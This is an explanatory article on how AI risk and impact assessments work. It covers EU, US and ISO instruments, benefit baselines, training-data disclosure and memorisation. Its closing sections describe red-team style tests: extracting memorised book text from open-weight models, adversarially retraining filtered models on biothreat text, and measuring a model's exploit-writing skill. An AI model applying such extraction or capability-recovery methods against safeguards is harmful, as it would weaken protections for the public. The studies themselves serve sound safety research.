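# What AI Risk Assessments Ask, and How the Answers Shape the Verdict

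## What an AI risk assessment is and what it asks for

An AI risk assessment is a structured review of the harm an AI system could cause. Reviewers identify possible harms, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and compare the result with a standard of what is acceptable. Public bodies carry out these reviews before automating decisions about public benefits or permits, employers before adopting hiring software, and AI companies before releasing a new model. An impact assessment is a risk assessment that focuses on effects on people, society and the environment, and usually covers benefits as well as harms.

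Reviewers need to know what the system is for, what data its makers trained it on, what it can do, whom it affects, where and how widely it will run, how it affects the environment, and what safeguards are in place. A different answer to any of these questions can change the verdict, even if the software stays the same. For example, a sensible reviewer would treat a language model that drafts marketing copy differently from the same model used to summarise asylum interviews.

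### Risk and its parts

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm (European Commission, *Article 3*). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the definitions in two international standards. ISO 31000, written for organisations of every kind, defines risk more widely, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including good effects. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for product safety, limits it to harm. A company could satisfy the wider definition by protecting its own revenue and legal position while giving little attention to people outside the company, so most assessments of AI's effects on people start from the narrower one.

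Likelihood is how probable a harm is (statisticians separate "likelihood" from "probability", but risk managers do not). Severity is how bad the harm is for those it strikes. Exposure is how many people or uses are open to it. The AI Act's definition has no separate term for exposure, and reviewers often fold it into one of the other two, which can hide a good deal. Suppose a system wrongly refuses one eligible benefit claimant in every 1,000. An office with 2,000 claims a year can expect two wrongful refusals, and a national agency with 2 million claims can expect 2,000. The error rate is identical, and so is the damage to each family. For repeated harms of this kind the quantities multiply:

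expected harm = exposure × likelihood per use × severity

The product of probability and severity is an average, which is of little use for rare disasters, whose probability nobody has the data to estimate with confidence. An average also doesn't show whether failures happen together. Copies of a single model can all fail on the same kind of input on the same day. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) lists such correlated failures across high-stakes uses among the possible causes of severe or catastrophic impacts.

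Inherent risk is the risk before anyone counts the safeguards, and residual risk is what remains after them. A safeguard is any technical, organisational or legal measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. The gap between inherent and residual risk is therefore a claim about how well the safeguards work. In older industries, long operating experience supports such claims. Ziosi and colleagues find far less evidence for the newest AI safeguards, some of which have no sustained record in real conditions.

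Many developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, report marginal risk instead, which is the difference between the risk with their model and the risk at some baseline. They do not agree on the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues list comparisons with human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. The choice of baseline can determine the result of the assessment. If every company compares its model with its rivals' latest release, each new model adds only a little risk, and the total can rise for years without appearing in any single report.

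### Models, systems and the organisations behind them

An AI model is the trained component, and an AI system is the model together with the software, people and setting around it. EU law makes a similar distinction in recital 97, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, which treats models as essential components that become systems only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. Many harms depend on the rest of the system. A model that ranks job applicants badly does little damage if a recruiter reads every application, but a great deal if the recruiter opens only the top ten.

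The developer builds the model or system, and the deployer uses it on or for other people. The AI Act calls the developer the "provider", a term that also covers a company that commissions a system from someone else and sells it under its own name. Deployers include firms and public authorities, but not people who use an AI system for personal, non-professional purposes.

What an organisation knows about an AI system depends on its role. Suppose a laboratory trains a language model, a software firm builds it into a recruitment tool, and a hospital uses the tool to shortlist nurses. The laboratory knows the training data and the test results. The software firm knows which instructions and filters it added. Only the hospital knows who applies and what its managers do with the shortlist. None of them can complete a full assessment alone, and Ziosi and colleagues find no standard way to list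 the dependencies between such organisations or to say who is responsible where their products connect. Reuse complicates this further, because a firm that retrains a purchased model on its own data becomes partly a developer itself.

### The stages, and where the judging happens

Standards differ in detail, but Ziosi and colleagues draw five stages of risk management from them: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. For example, a city might go through these stages if it wanted software to choose which housing-benefit claims to check for fraud.

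In planning, the city sets the scope of the review by recording which claims the software will see, which staff will use it, who supplies it and who might be affected. It also sets its acceptance criterion, the rule for how much remaining risk it will tolerate. Some industries express this rule as a number. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Frontier AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. These thresholds are only a proxy for risk, because they don't account for who would misuse the ability or how well the targets can defend themselves.

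Identification produces a list of what could go wrong, usually called a risk register. Reviewers look for sources of risk, events, consequences and existing controls. In the city's case, a source might be old fraud records that come disproportionately from a few districts. The event would be a series of fraud flags against honest claimants there, and the consequence would be late payments and perhaps evictions. A control would be a caseworker who checks each flag before any payment stops.

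Reviewers gather most of their information during analysis. They draw on internal sources, such as the developer's own tests, and on independent assessors, complaints, incident databases and data on how people use the system once it is running. They then estimate likelihood and severity. A general-purpose model has no single use to study, so they trace chains of events. Ziosi and colleagues sketch one in which criminals use AI to harvest email addresses, generate malware and write convincing phishing messages aimed at small firms. Each step takes less time and skill than before, attacks become more frequent and succeed more often, and the firms lose more money. Each link in the chain needs its own evidence, and a test of whether the model can write malware covers only one.

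In the evaluation stage, the city compares its estimates with the criterion it set in planning and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the city moves to mitigation, for example by removing a misleading data field or requiring a second caseworker to confirm each flag, and then assesses the risk again. The city repeats this process until the risk is acceptable or it gives up the project.

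The evaluation stage is meant to judge the information gathered from planning through analysis, but some of the judging happens much earlier. If a city leaves claimants' families out of the scope, it will gather no evidence about them, and the final comparison cannot make up for the omission. The order of the stages also matters because an organisation that picks its acceptance criterion after seeing the estimates can make almost any result pass.

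### The main families of assessment

Government questionnaires are review forms with scored answers. The best known is Canada's. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page describes it as mandatory under the federal directive on automated decision-making, and departments must publish their results.

Rights-based assessments come mainly from European law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires a data protection impact assessment when a use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The organisation describes the processing, tests whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and its measures against them. Article 27 of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 27*) adds a fundamental rights impact assessment for public bodies and certain private deployers of high-risk systems. The two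 assessments will overlap, and an amending regulation (European Union, 2026) lets deployers refer to their data protection assessment instead of repeating it. The new duty is not yet in force. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III start to apply on 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

The most directly relevant voluntary standard is ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment*, which two international standards bodies published in May 2025. It offers guidance to organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also has a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, first issued in 2023, which divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Following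 either document does not create a legal presumption that a system complies with the EU's AI Act. Only the EU's harmonised standards do, and European Parliament Research counts just one of those by October 2026, on quality management.

Developers of the most capable models also write reports, such as Anthropic's Risk Reports, under their own safety policies, and public rules now support this practice. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Ziosi and colleagues describe its main requirements for the riskiest models: evaluations, independent external assessors under specified conditions, and monitoring after release. Like the ISO and NIST documents, the Code creates no presumption of compliance, as the European Union restated in its 2026 amendments. In the United States, California's Transparency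 in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. New York enacted the broadly similar RAISE Act in December 2025.

### What each instrument covers

The contents list of ISO/IEC 42005 is a good guide to the information a full assessment covers. Its documentation chapter first covers the system's description, functions and capabilities, purpose, and intended and unintended uses, then data and data quality. Algorithms and models come next, each with one heading on what the organisation uses and another on how it was developed. The chapter then covers the deployment environment, including geography and languages; the people directly affected and other interested parties; benefits and harms; failures and foreseeable misuse; and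 measures to address harms and benefits. The section on benefits and harms is the longest in the chapter, at about three pages.

The table compares a slightly condensed version of that list with four other instruments. A dash means the instrument has no item of its own on the subject.

| Kind of information | ISO/IEC 42005 | NIST framework | Canada's questionnaire | EU AI Act, Article 27 | EU Code of Practice |
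|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and benefits | Purpose, intended uses, benefits | Intended purposes, beneficial uses, costs | Reasons for automation, positive impacts | Deployer's process and the system's place in it | Expected uses |
| Misuse and failure | Unintended uses, failures, misuse | Limitations, past incidents | Risk of exploitation | – | Risk models and scenarios |
| Data | Sources and quality | Third-party data | Personal information, security class, bias and accuracy | – | Training data |
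| Model and capabilities | Algorithms, models and their development | Capabilities against benchmarks | Capabilities, explainability, learning in use | Through the provider's information | Capabilities, tendencies, external evaluations |
| People affected | Directly affected and other parties | Individuals, groups, communities, society | Disadvantaged groups, disability, identity factors | Categories of people and groups | The public and society as a whole |
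| Place, scale and time | Geography, languages, complexity | Prospective settings | Business line, duration of effects | Period and frequency of use | Context, monitoring after release |
| Environmental costs | No separate heading | Impacts on the planet | Sustainability of ecosystems | – | Energy consumption |
| Safeguards | Measures for harms and benefits | Responses to priority risks | Consultation, data quality, fairness, privacy | Human oversight, complaints, governance | Mitigations and a safety margin |

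The gaps follow from who fills in the form. Article 27 is for deployers, such as hospitals and welfare offices. It has no item on training data because deployers seldom have access to that data and must rely on what the provider hands over. It is unusually specific about the period and frequency of use, which deployers do know. The Code of Practice is for the makers of models and has the opposite bias. Its safety provisions concern systemic risk, which the European Commission text of Article 3 ties to the capabilities of the most advanced models and to effects that can spread at scale. An unfair shortlist at a single hospital falls well short of that, even if a frontier model produced it. Environmental harm has the weakest coverage overall. The introduction to ISO/IEC 42005 names it as a concern, but the standard's contents list has no heading for it.

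### From information to judgement

An answer on a form matters only if it changes some part of the judgement. The next table lists each kind of information and the quantity it mainly changes, using the definitions above.

| Kind of information | Mainly changes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Severity | A bad film recommendation costs an evening; a wrongful benefit refusal can cost a home |
| Expected benefits and the alternative | Benefit | They show what people forgo if the system stays out of use |
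| Misuse and failure | Likelihood | They open routes to harm that ordinary use lacks |
| Training and input data | Likelihood | Gaps in the data make errors more probable, often for particular groups |
| Capabilities | Severity | They fix the worst harm within reach |
| People affected | Severity | An error hurts more when the person cannot appeal or absorb the loss |
| Place and scale of use | Exposure | They determine how many people and decisions the system touches |
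| Records of use and incidents | Likelihood | Observed failures replace guesses |
| Environmental costs | Severity | Some energy use is certain; its size is the open question |
| Safeguards | Credit for safeguards | They separate residual from inherent risk |

One answer can affect several parts of the assessment. Greater capability can make a system's mistakes rarer while increasing what a malicious user could do with it, and it usually raises the benefit as well. The number of people affected belongs under exposure, while their circumstances belong under severity. Reviewers who confuse the two can count one fact twice, for instance by raising both severity and exposure because a system serves "vulnerable people", when nobody has established how many there are.

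Organisations use the same answers to decide how closely to examine a system and, later, whether to go ahead with it. Under the EU's AI Act, the level of scrutiny depends largely on the type of use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists four levels, from prohibited practices down to minimal risk, and software that sorts job applicants' CVs counts as high-risk before anyone has measured its error rate. General-purpose models have no single use to classify, so EU law sorts them by capability. In Canada, the questionnaire produces an impact level, which determines the type of peer review and how far humans must take part in decisions.

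Manage 1.1 in the NIST framework calls for a determination of whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed. Where risks are unacceptable, including where catastrophic risks are present, the framework recommends safely halting both until the risks can be managed. Barrett and colleagues advise developers of the largest models to update their work on risk at each go/no-go decision, including decisions about major investments in development, so the question of whether to proceed comes up more than once and well before release. The ISO standard has separate headings for the approval process and for thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses.

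The decision about how much scrutiny a system needs comes early and relies on information that is easy to get, mainly a description of the system's purpose and the people it affects. The go-ahead decision relies on test results and evidence about safeguards, which take far more work to produce. An early mistake is harder to catch when it puts a dangerous system in too low a category, because the system may never undergo the tests that would have revealed the error. Putting a harmless system in too high a category wastes time and money, but somebody will probably notice. Suppliers have a motive to seek a lower category, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies may game definitions and thresholds to lighten their regulatory burden. The description of the system's purpose is the easiest answer to slant, because the supplier usually writes it.

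## Purpose, expected benefits and the alternative

A usable statement of purpose names the task the system will do, the people it will affect and the decision its output will feed. From "Rank new housing-benefit claims so that caseworkers can choose 50 a week to check by hand", a reviewer can work out the likely harms. Some honest claimants might rank near the top every time they apply, and caseworkers might come to treat a high rank as proof of fraud. Testers also know to measure how many of the 50 claims contain errors and who filed the rest. A reviewer can do almost nothing with "improve the efficiency of benefits administration", and the sponsor could
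 report a drop in processing time and call the project a success.

The purpose has to come first because, as Ziosi and colleagues note, the planning stage already determines which impacts get attention and how the organisation will measure success or failure.

### Intended use, misuse and drift

The EU's AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as set out in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Because sales material counts, a provider can't advertise a tool for picking out underperforming staff and then disown that use in the manual.

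The same law defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. This includes misuse without malice, such as a tired nurse treating an automatic summary of a consultation as a diagnosis. The definition also limits what a supplier gains from stating a narrow purpose. A company might write "for research only" on a tool that it sells to clinics, in the hope of lighter scrutiny. A competent reviewer would still assess clinical use, which is outside the stated purpose but easy to foresee.

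General-purpose models are much harder to treat this way. Ziosi and colleagues call methods for anticipating misuse immature, especially for frontier systems, because what such a system can do depends on the prompt, the tools connected to it and the products other firms build on it. Some developers publish model cards or system cards, short documents that record intended uses and known limitations, but adoption is uneven and most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. NIST's framework partly addresses this with profiles for particular sectors, such as finance or healthcare, where a reviewer can at least picture the users.

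The way people use a system can also depart from its stated purpose without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the city loses a third of its caseworkers, and those who remain stop opening low-ranked claims and suspend payment on high-ranked ones before checking them. The software hasn't changed, but caseworkers now treat its ranking as a decision, and the old test results don't show whether it is fit for that use.

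US federal rules treat a large enough shift of this kind as a change to the system. The rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for federal agencies. The memorandum counts a significant change in a system's context, scope or intended purpose as a "significant modification" if it makes earlier evaluations or documentation misleading. Agencies must plan how they will reassess a system after such a change, and their monitoring must be able to detect changes in the context of use. Gradual drift is still easy to miss because it doesn't happen at a single identifiable moment. To detect it, an agency would have to watch what its staff do with the output, for example by counting how often they overrule it.

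### What M-25-21 requires

The memorandum's main duties apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, decisions on benefits and federal hiring. The memorandum does not cover national security systems.

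Before an agency deploys a high-impact use of AI, it must complete an impact assessment. The assessment opens with the intended purpose and the expected benefit, which the agency must support with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis". The analysis can cover costs, customer experience and other positive outcomes, and it must compare them with the agency's existing processes. The agency also sets out its direct costs, any expected savings, and the potential impacts of using the AI and of not using it. A reviewer within the agency who was not involved in development then looks for gaps, and any comments go to the official who signs to accept the risk.

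In a good answer for the claim-ranking tool, the agency might report that caseworkers now find an error in one of every 20 claims they check, predict that they will find one in every eight with the tool, and commit to counting the results for six months. The signing official could then hold the project to those figures. OMB's wording also lets an agency offer qualitative analysis in place of metrics, so a much weaker answer, such as a few paragraphs about faster service, could pass.

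OMB requires agencies to compare the AI with what they do now, but not with a simpler fix, such as a shorter form, a few fixed rules or two more clerks. Agencies also do not have to say who gets each benefit. A single total can hide the fact that the agency gets the savings while applicants are harmed by wrongful refusals.

Pilots are exempt from these practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. That seems reasonable, since a pilot is often the easiest way to measure the actual benefit. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations.

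M-25-21 still applied in autumn 2026. The White House list of OMB memoranda showed no replacement up to late June, and in August the government's personnel office issued guidance on applying it to hiring. On 30 September, FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported that the Small Business Administration's inspector general wanted the agency to classify its high-impact uses better. An executive order issued on 29 September told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but it left existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name*. The basic approach had already survived a change of president, when M-25-21 replaced a Biden-era memorandum. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both documents to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, academics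 and industry.

### Supporting a decision or making it

An agency that decides a use is not high-impact can skip the impact assessment, including the written case for the benefit. That classification depends largely on whether the agency describes the tool as making a decision or only supporting one.

Federal hiring is the clearest recent example. OMB presumes that AI used for pre-employment screening and hiring is high-impact, although an official can rebut that presumption in writing. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) sent agencies its own reading of the rule. It concluded that AI used to write job announcements, evaluate applicants or review files before an offer is not high-impact in most instances, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OPM reasoned that when an official independently reviews the supporting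 data and logic before adopting the AI's work, that review justifies the decision, and the AI's output is no longer the principal basis for it. Where a use is still high-impact, OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* directs agencies to follow the minimum practices or request a waiver.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that the guidance was generally a positive step because it gave agencies clear instructions. But Anex-Ries objected to how it treated applicant evaluation. A tool that summarises candidates and recommends some of them will probably greatly influence who gets the job, and under OPM's reading it can still be exempt from the safeguards.

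The objection is strong, because OMB itself wrote that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, and it counts AI that merely informs a decision as a possible source of risk. OPM's reading holds only if the official independently reviews each applicant, which going through 200 AI summaries in an afternoon would not achieve. Real review takes time that agencies may not have. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes an Agriculture Department IT manager who said in October that the department no longer had the resources to keep a human in the loop. He was not talking about hiring, but a personnel office short of staff would face the same problem.

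### The baseline

Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims a year from people who qualify, and its staff wrongly refuse 6% of them, or 600 people. A tool that would replace the staff would wrongly refuse 4%, or 400 people, so the switch would mean 200 fewer wrongful refusals a year. An assessment that counted only the tool's 400 errors could reject it and miss this improvement. The staff's record is the baseline, and the marginal-risk figures that frontier developers report are based on the same kind of comparison.

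The net figure of 200 can result from much larger gains and losses. If the tool and the staff make entirely different mistakes, 600 people gain from the switch and 400 lose money they would have received under the old arrangement.

Now suppose that 2,000 of the claimants have irregular earnings, from seasonal work for instance, and 8,000 have regular wages. The staff make mistakes at the same rate in both groups. The tool was trained mostly on wage earners' records, so it wrongly refuses 2% of the regular earners and 12% of the irregular ones. The staff explain each refusal in a letter, and appeals correct 70% of their errors. The tool sends a standard notice with no reasons, and appeals correct only 30% of its errors.

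| | Staff | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 600 | 400 |
| – of people with regular wages | 480 | 160 |
| – of people with irregular earnings | 120 | 240 |
| Corrected on appeal | 420 | 120 |
| Never corrected | 180 | 280 |

This comparison leaves out appeals and considers only who bears the errors. If a wrongful refusal does one unit of harm to a regular earner and *s* units to an irregular earner, the staff cause 480 + 120*s* units of harm and the tool causes 160 + 240*s*. The tool does more harm than the staff when *s* exceeds about 2.7. It could easily be that high if most regular earners can wait for a back payment and most irregular earners are a month from eviction.

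Appeals can reverse the result even if every error does equal damage. The tool makes a third fewer mistakes than the staff but leaves 100 more people with a wrong decision that nobody corrects. To match the staff, the office would have to correct 55% of the tool's errors on appeal. In this example, the quality of the appeals process matters more than the tool's two-point advantage in accuracy. OMB requires agencies to offer people affected by high-impact AI timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.

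The verdict also depends on which alternative the tool is compared with. If a clearer application form would cut the staff's error rate to 3%, the office could reduce wrongful refusals to 300 without buying any AI. The tool would produce 100 more errors than that option, even before considering who bears them. Comparing the tool only with the present process would miss this, and if the office is badly run, almost any new tool would look good by that comparison.

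Someone also has to measure the 6%. An office that has never rechecked a sample of its own decisions doesn't know its error rate, and a sponsor who wants the project approved has a reason to guess high. The fairest test is to give the same past claims to the tool and the staff, then have a third party settle the cases where they disagree and a sample of those where they agree.

### Forecasts and measurements

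Benefit claims usually come from the people who want the project to go ahead. These claims are forecasts, because the assessment takes place before deployment, and the sponsor has little to gain from checking later whether they came true.

OPM's case for AI in hiring starts with the average time to hire a federal employee, which its *Hey Siri Hire a Federal Employee* puts at 87 days. MeriTalk reports a governmentwide goal of 80. The 87-day average doesn't show how much time AI would save. An agency would need to know how many of those days are spent on steps the software can shorten, and whether the people it hires faster do the job well.

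The State Department's chatbot, StateChat, is already in use, but the public figure for its benefit is still an estimate. Will reports that a department official estimated it saves about two hours per person a week on average. That is 5% of a 40-hour week, a large gain across a big department if the estimate is right. To check it, the department could give the tool to some offices a few months before others and compare how much work of the same quality each group finishes. It would have to subtract the time staff spend correcting the chatbot's answers.

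M-25-21 partly requires this kind of follow-up. Agencies must update their impact assessments periodically, and chief AI officers must set up ways to measure how effective high-impact systems are. But the ongoing monitoring OMB describes is mainly meant to detect adverse impacts, and no clause specifically requires an agency to compare the forecast benefit with the measured one and publish the difference.

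Wong, Otles, Donnelly and colleagues (2021) did make such a comparison, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They tested a widely used tool from the software company Epic that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital. They measured accuracy as the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. The model missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases, even though it raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations.

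The study also compared the model with what doctors were already doing. The model flagged a patient who had not received antibiotics in time in only 183 of the sepsis cases, or 7%. These were the patients an alert might have helped, but the study measured only missed opportunities and did not show how many lives alerts would have saved. A hospital that relied on Epic's accuracy figures could not have known how small this group was.

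## Training data

Training data is the material a model learns from, such as web pages, photographs or old case files. Facts about this data suggest where a system will fail, but are much less useful for estimating how often. For example, a reviewer who knew that the benefits tool in the example above had learned mostly from wage earners' records could have predicted before any testing that it would have trouble with irregular earnings, but not the size of the problem.

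### What reviewers ask, and what the law makes public

Reviewers ask where the data came from, when and how the developer collected it, and whether the people who wrote it or appear in it agreed to this use. Dates matter because a model trained on benefit claims from 2019 won't reflect rules that changed in 2023. Reviewers also ask about licences, personal details (especially sensitive ones, such as health or religion) and the languages and populations the data covers. If the data has labels, which are the answers the model should learn to give, they ask for the labellers' instructions and a measure of how often two labellers disagreed about the same item. The developer should also explain what it filtered out and why. The assessment should cover the labellers' pay and their exposure to disturbing material, since the system affects them too. Many of these questions come from *Datasheets for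 Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018), which proposed that every dataset should come with a document on its origin, contents and suitable uses.

Two laws now require developers to publish part of this information. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released since January 2022 and lists 12 categories of information for developers to publish, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026).

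| Subject | EU template | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Names of large public datasets; the top 10% of scraped web domains by volume | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Dates | Latest collection date; period of web crawling | Collection period, whether collection continues, date of first use |
| Collection method | Crawlers used and their behaviour, for example at paywalls | – |
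| Consent and licence | Whether the provider used licensed data; how it respected copyright opt-outs | Whether data is under copyright; whether the developer bought or licensed it |
| Personal data | Which of the provider's own services supplied user data | Whether datasets contain personal information |
| Languages and populations | Languages; regional or demographic features where readily available | – |
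| Labelling | Human-labelled data, as one type of source | Types of labels |
| Filtering | Removal of illegal content | Any cleaning or modification, and its purpose |
| Labelling workers | – | – |

The EU form requires the most detail about data that is already public. Providers must name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text or images. For data licensed from rightsholders, they need only state that they used it and what type it was. They report size in three broad bands. The middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so two models can fall in the same band even if one was trained on thousands of times more text than the other. Providers don't have to disclose the mix of sources. A reviewer could learn that a model's data included Polish without learning whether Polish made up 5% of it or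 0.05%.

The EU duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and compliance started slowly. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, as they report in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. They built a 242-item scorecard specifically for the EU form, unlike broader ones such as the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and applied it to five documents from Microsoft and other developers. The Swiss model Apertus scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. A data summary for Microsoft's Phi-4, which Microsoft had not labelled as the legally required document, scored 33% and 25%. Asked whether it had trained on public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

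A high score shows that a developer filled in the form well. Bria AI scored 100% on most sections partly because it trains only on licensed data, and the form requires very little information about licensed data. The researchers had only the documents, so they could not check the answers against the data itself.

By August 2026, when EU enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab had assessed 39 public summaries of training data and counted 20 as still missing, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. Google, Anthropic and Mistral had published theirs by then, but on pages that the researchers found largely by chance. The Commission's AI Office can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's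 *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025.

California's law is in force, but Elon Musk's company xAI sued to overturn it in December 2025. In March a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026)). The company took its appeal to the Ninth Circuit on 18 November, and the court had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). An illustrator can use a California summary to find out where a dataset came from and when the developer collected it, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

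### Gaps and labels

Training adjusts a model to reduce its average error over the examples in the data. Suppose seasonal workers make up 2% of those examples and the model gets 30% of their cases wrong. Those mistakes add only 0.6 percentage points to the average error, so fixing them barely improves it. The model learns the patterns of regular wage earners and applies them to everybody. If an office in a fishing town then adopts the model, and a third of its claimants work seasonally, the same weakness adds 10 percentage points to the error rate, and nearly all the extra mistakes affect seasonal workers.

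Xuan, Yang and colleagues measured a gap of this kind between languages in *MMLU-ProX* (2025). They tested 36 language models on the same 11,829 exam-style questions in 29 languages. Scores dropped markedly in languages with little digital text to train on, with gaps of up to 24.3%. The questions were identical, so harder subject matter can't explain the difference. Awkward translations might explain some of it, and the researchers did not test the cause directly by varying the training data. Still, one would expect this pattern from thin coverage, and a reviewer who sees a language missing from a data summary has good reason to demand a test in that language.

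Better coverage doesn't help if the labels are wrong. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 claimants, 50 of whom have made a false claim. The benefits office checks a random 400 claimants in the first district and a random 100 in the second. It finds 20 false claims in the first and 5 in the second, and files everyone else as honest, including the people it never checked. A model trained on those files learns that the first district is four times as risky, though the true rates are equal. The office follows the model and sends even more inspectors there, which makes next year's files more lopsided. If the developer tests the model on old files from the same office, it will look accurate because the test labels contain the same mistake.

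*Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes a version of this problem in a real welfare system. Amsterdam trained a model called Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations to select welfare applications for closer examination. In early tests, the model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones. The developers reweighted the training examples, which largely closed that gap in testing. When the city tried the model on live applications, it was instead biased against Dutch nationals and women, and the city dropped the project. It is not known how much of this came from the labels, since 3,400 cases is a small sample and new applicants may differ from old ones. But a reviewer who hears that a supplier has corrected its data should ask for results on new cases.

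### Memorised text

A language model learns by predicting the next token in its training text. When a passage appears many times, the model predicts best by reproducing it exactly, and can end up storing it nearly word for word. A user who types the opening may then get the rest. This can infringe copyright if the passage comes from a novel, or reveal private details to a stranger if it comes from a forum post that gives someone's name, diagnosis and phone number. The developer has no simple way to delete one record from a finished model.

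In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues took 50-token excerpts from books and calculated how likely each model was to continue with exactly the next 50 tokens. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the probability was above one half for 42% of the first Harry Potter book, but for only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a far less famous novel. An average across many books would have hidden that contrast. Because the researchers prompted the models with the books' own text, the results show what a model has stored rather than what ordinary users receive.

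The choice of test also affects the result. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records that Moonshot's older model Kimi K2 passed 76 of 256 checks that asked it to fill in missing words from literature, but all 30 checks for replayed *New York Times* articles. A model might know a missing word in a famous novel from reviews and study guides, so failing the first kind of check is weaker evidence of copying than reciting a page. For privacy, a reviewer would learn more by asking whether the developer removed duplicates and personal details before training, and then trying to extract personal details from the model.

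### Hazardous material

General web text and code include papers on dangerous viruses and write-ups of software flaws. A model trained on them learns the facts, and further training on practical tasks makes it better at using them. A malicious user can then ask it for help. A developer can try to keep the model from learning these facts by filtering the data before training.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data for some of them. They then retrained the filtered models on such text, as an attacker might. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. However, the filtered models could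 still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, so connecting one to a search engine could undo part of the benefit. Models of that size are also small by current standards.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried filtering at a much larger scale in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily during development, according to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot traced the rise to security-related material in mid-training, which follows the first broad training, and in a later stage called reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The company removed that material from both stages and kept general coding tasks.

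Moonshot then measured the effect with an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run arbitrary code. The scores below are Moonshot's own, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

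| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the data cuts | 90.5% |
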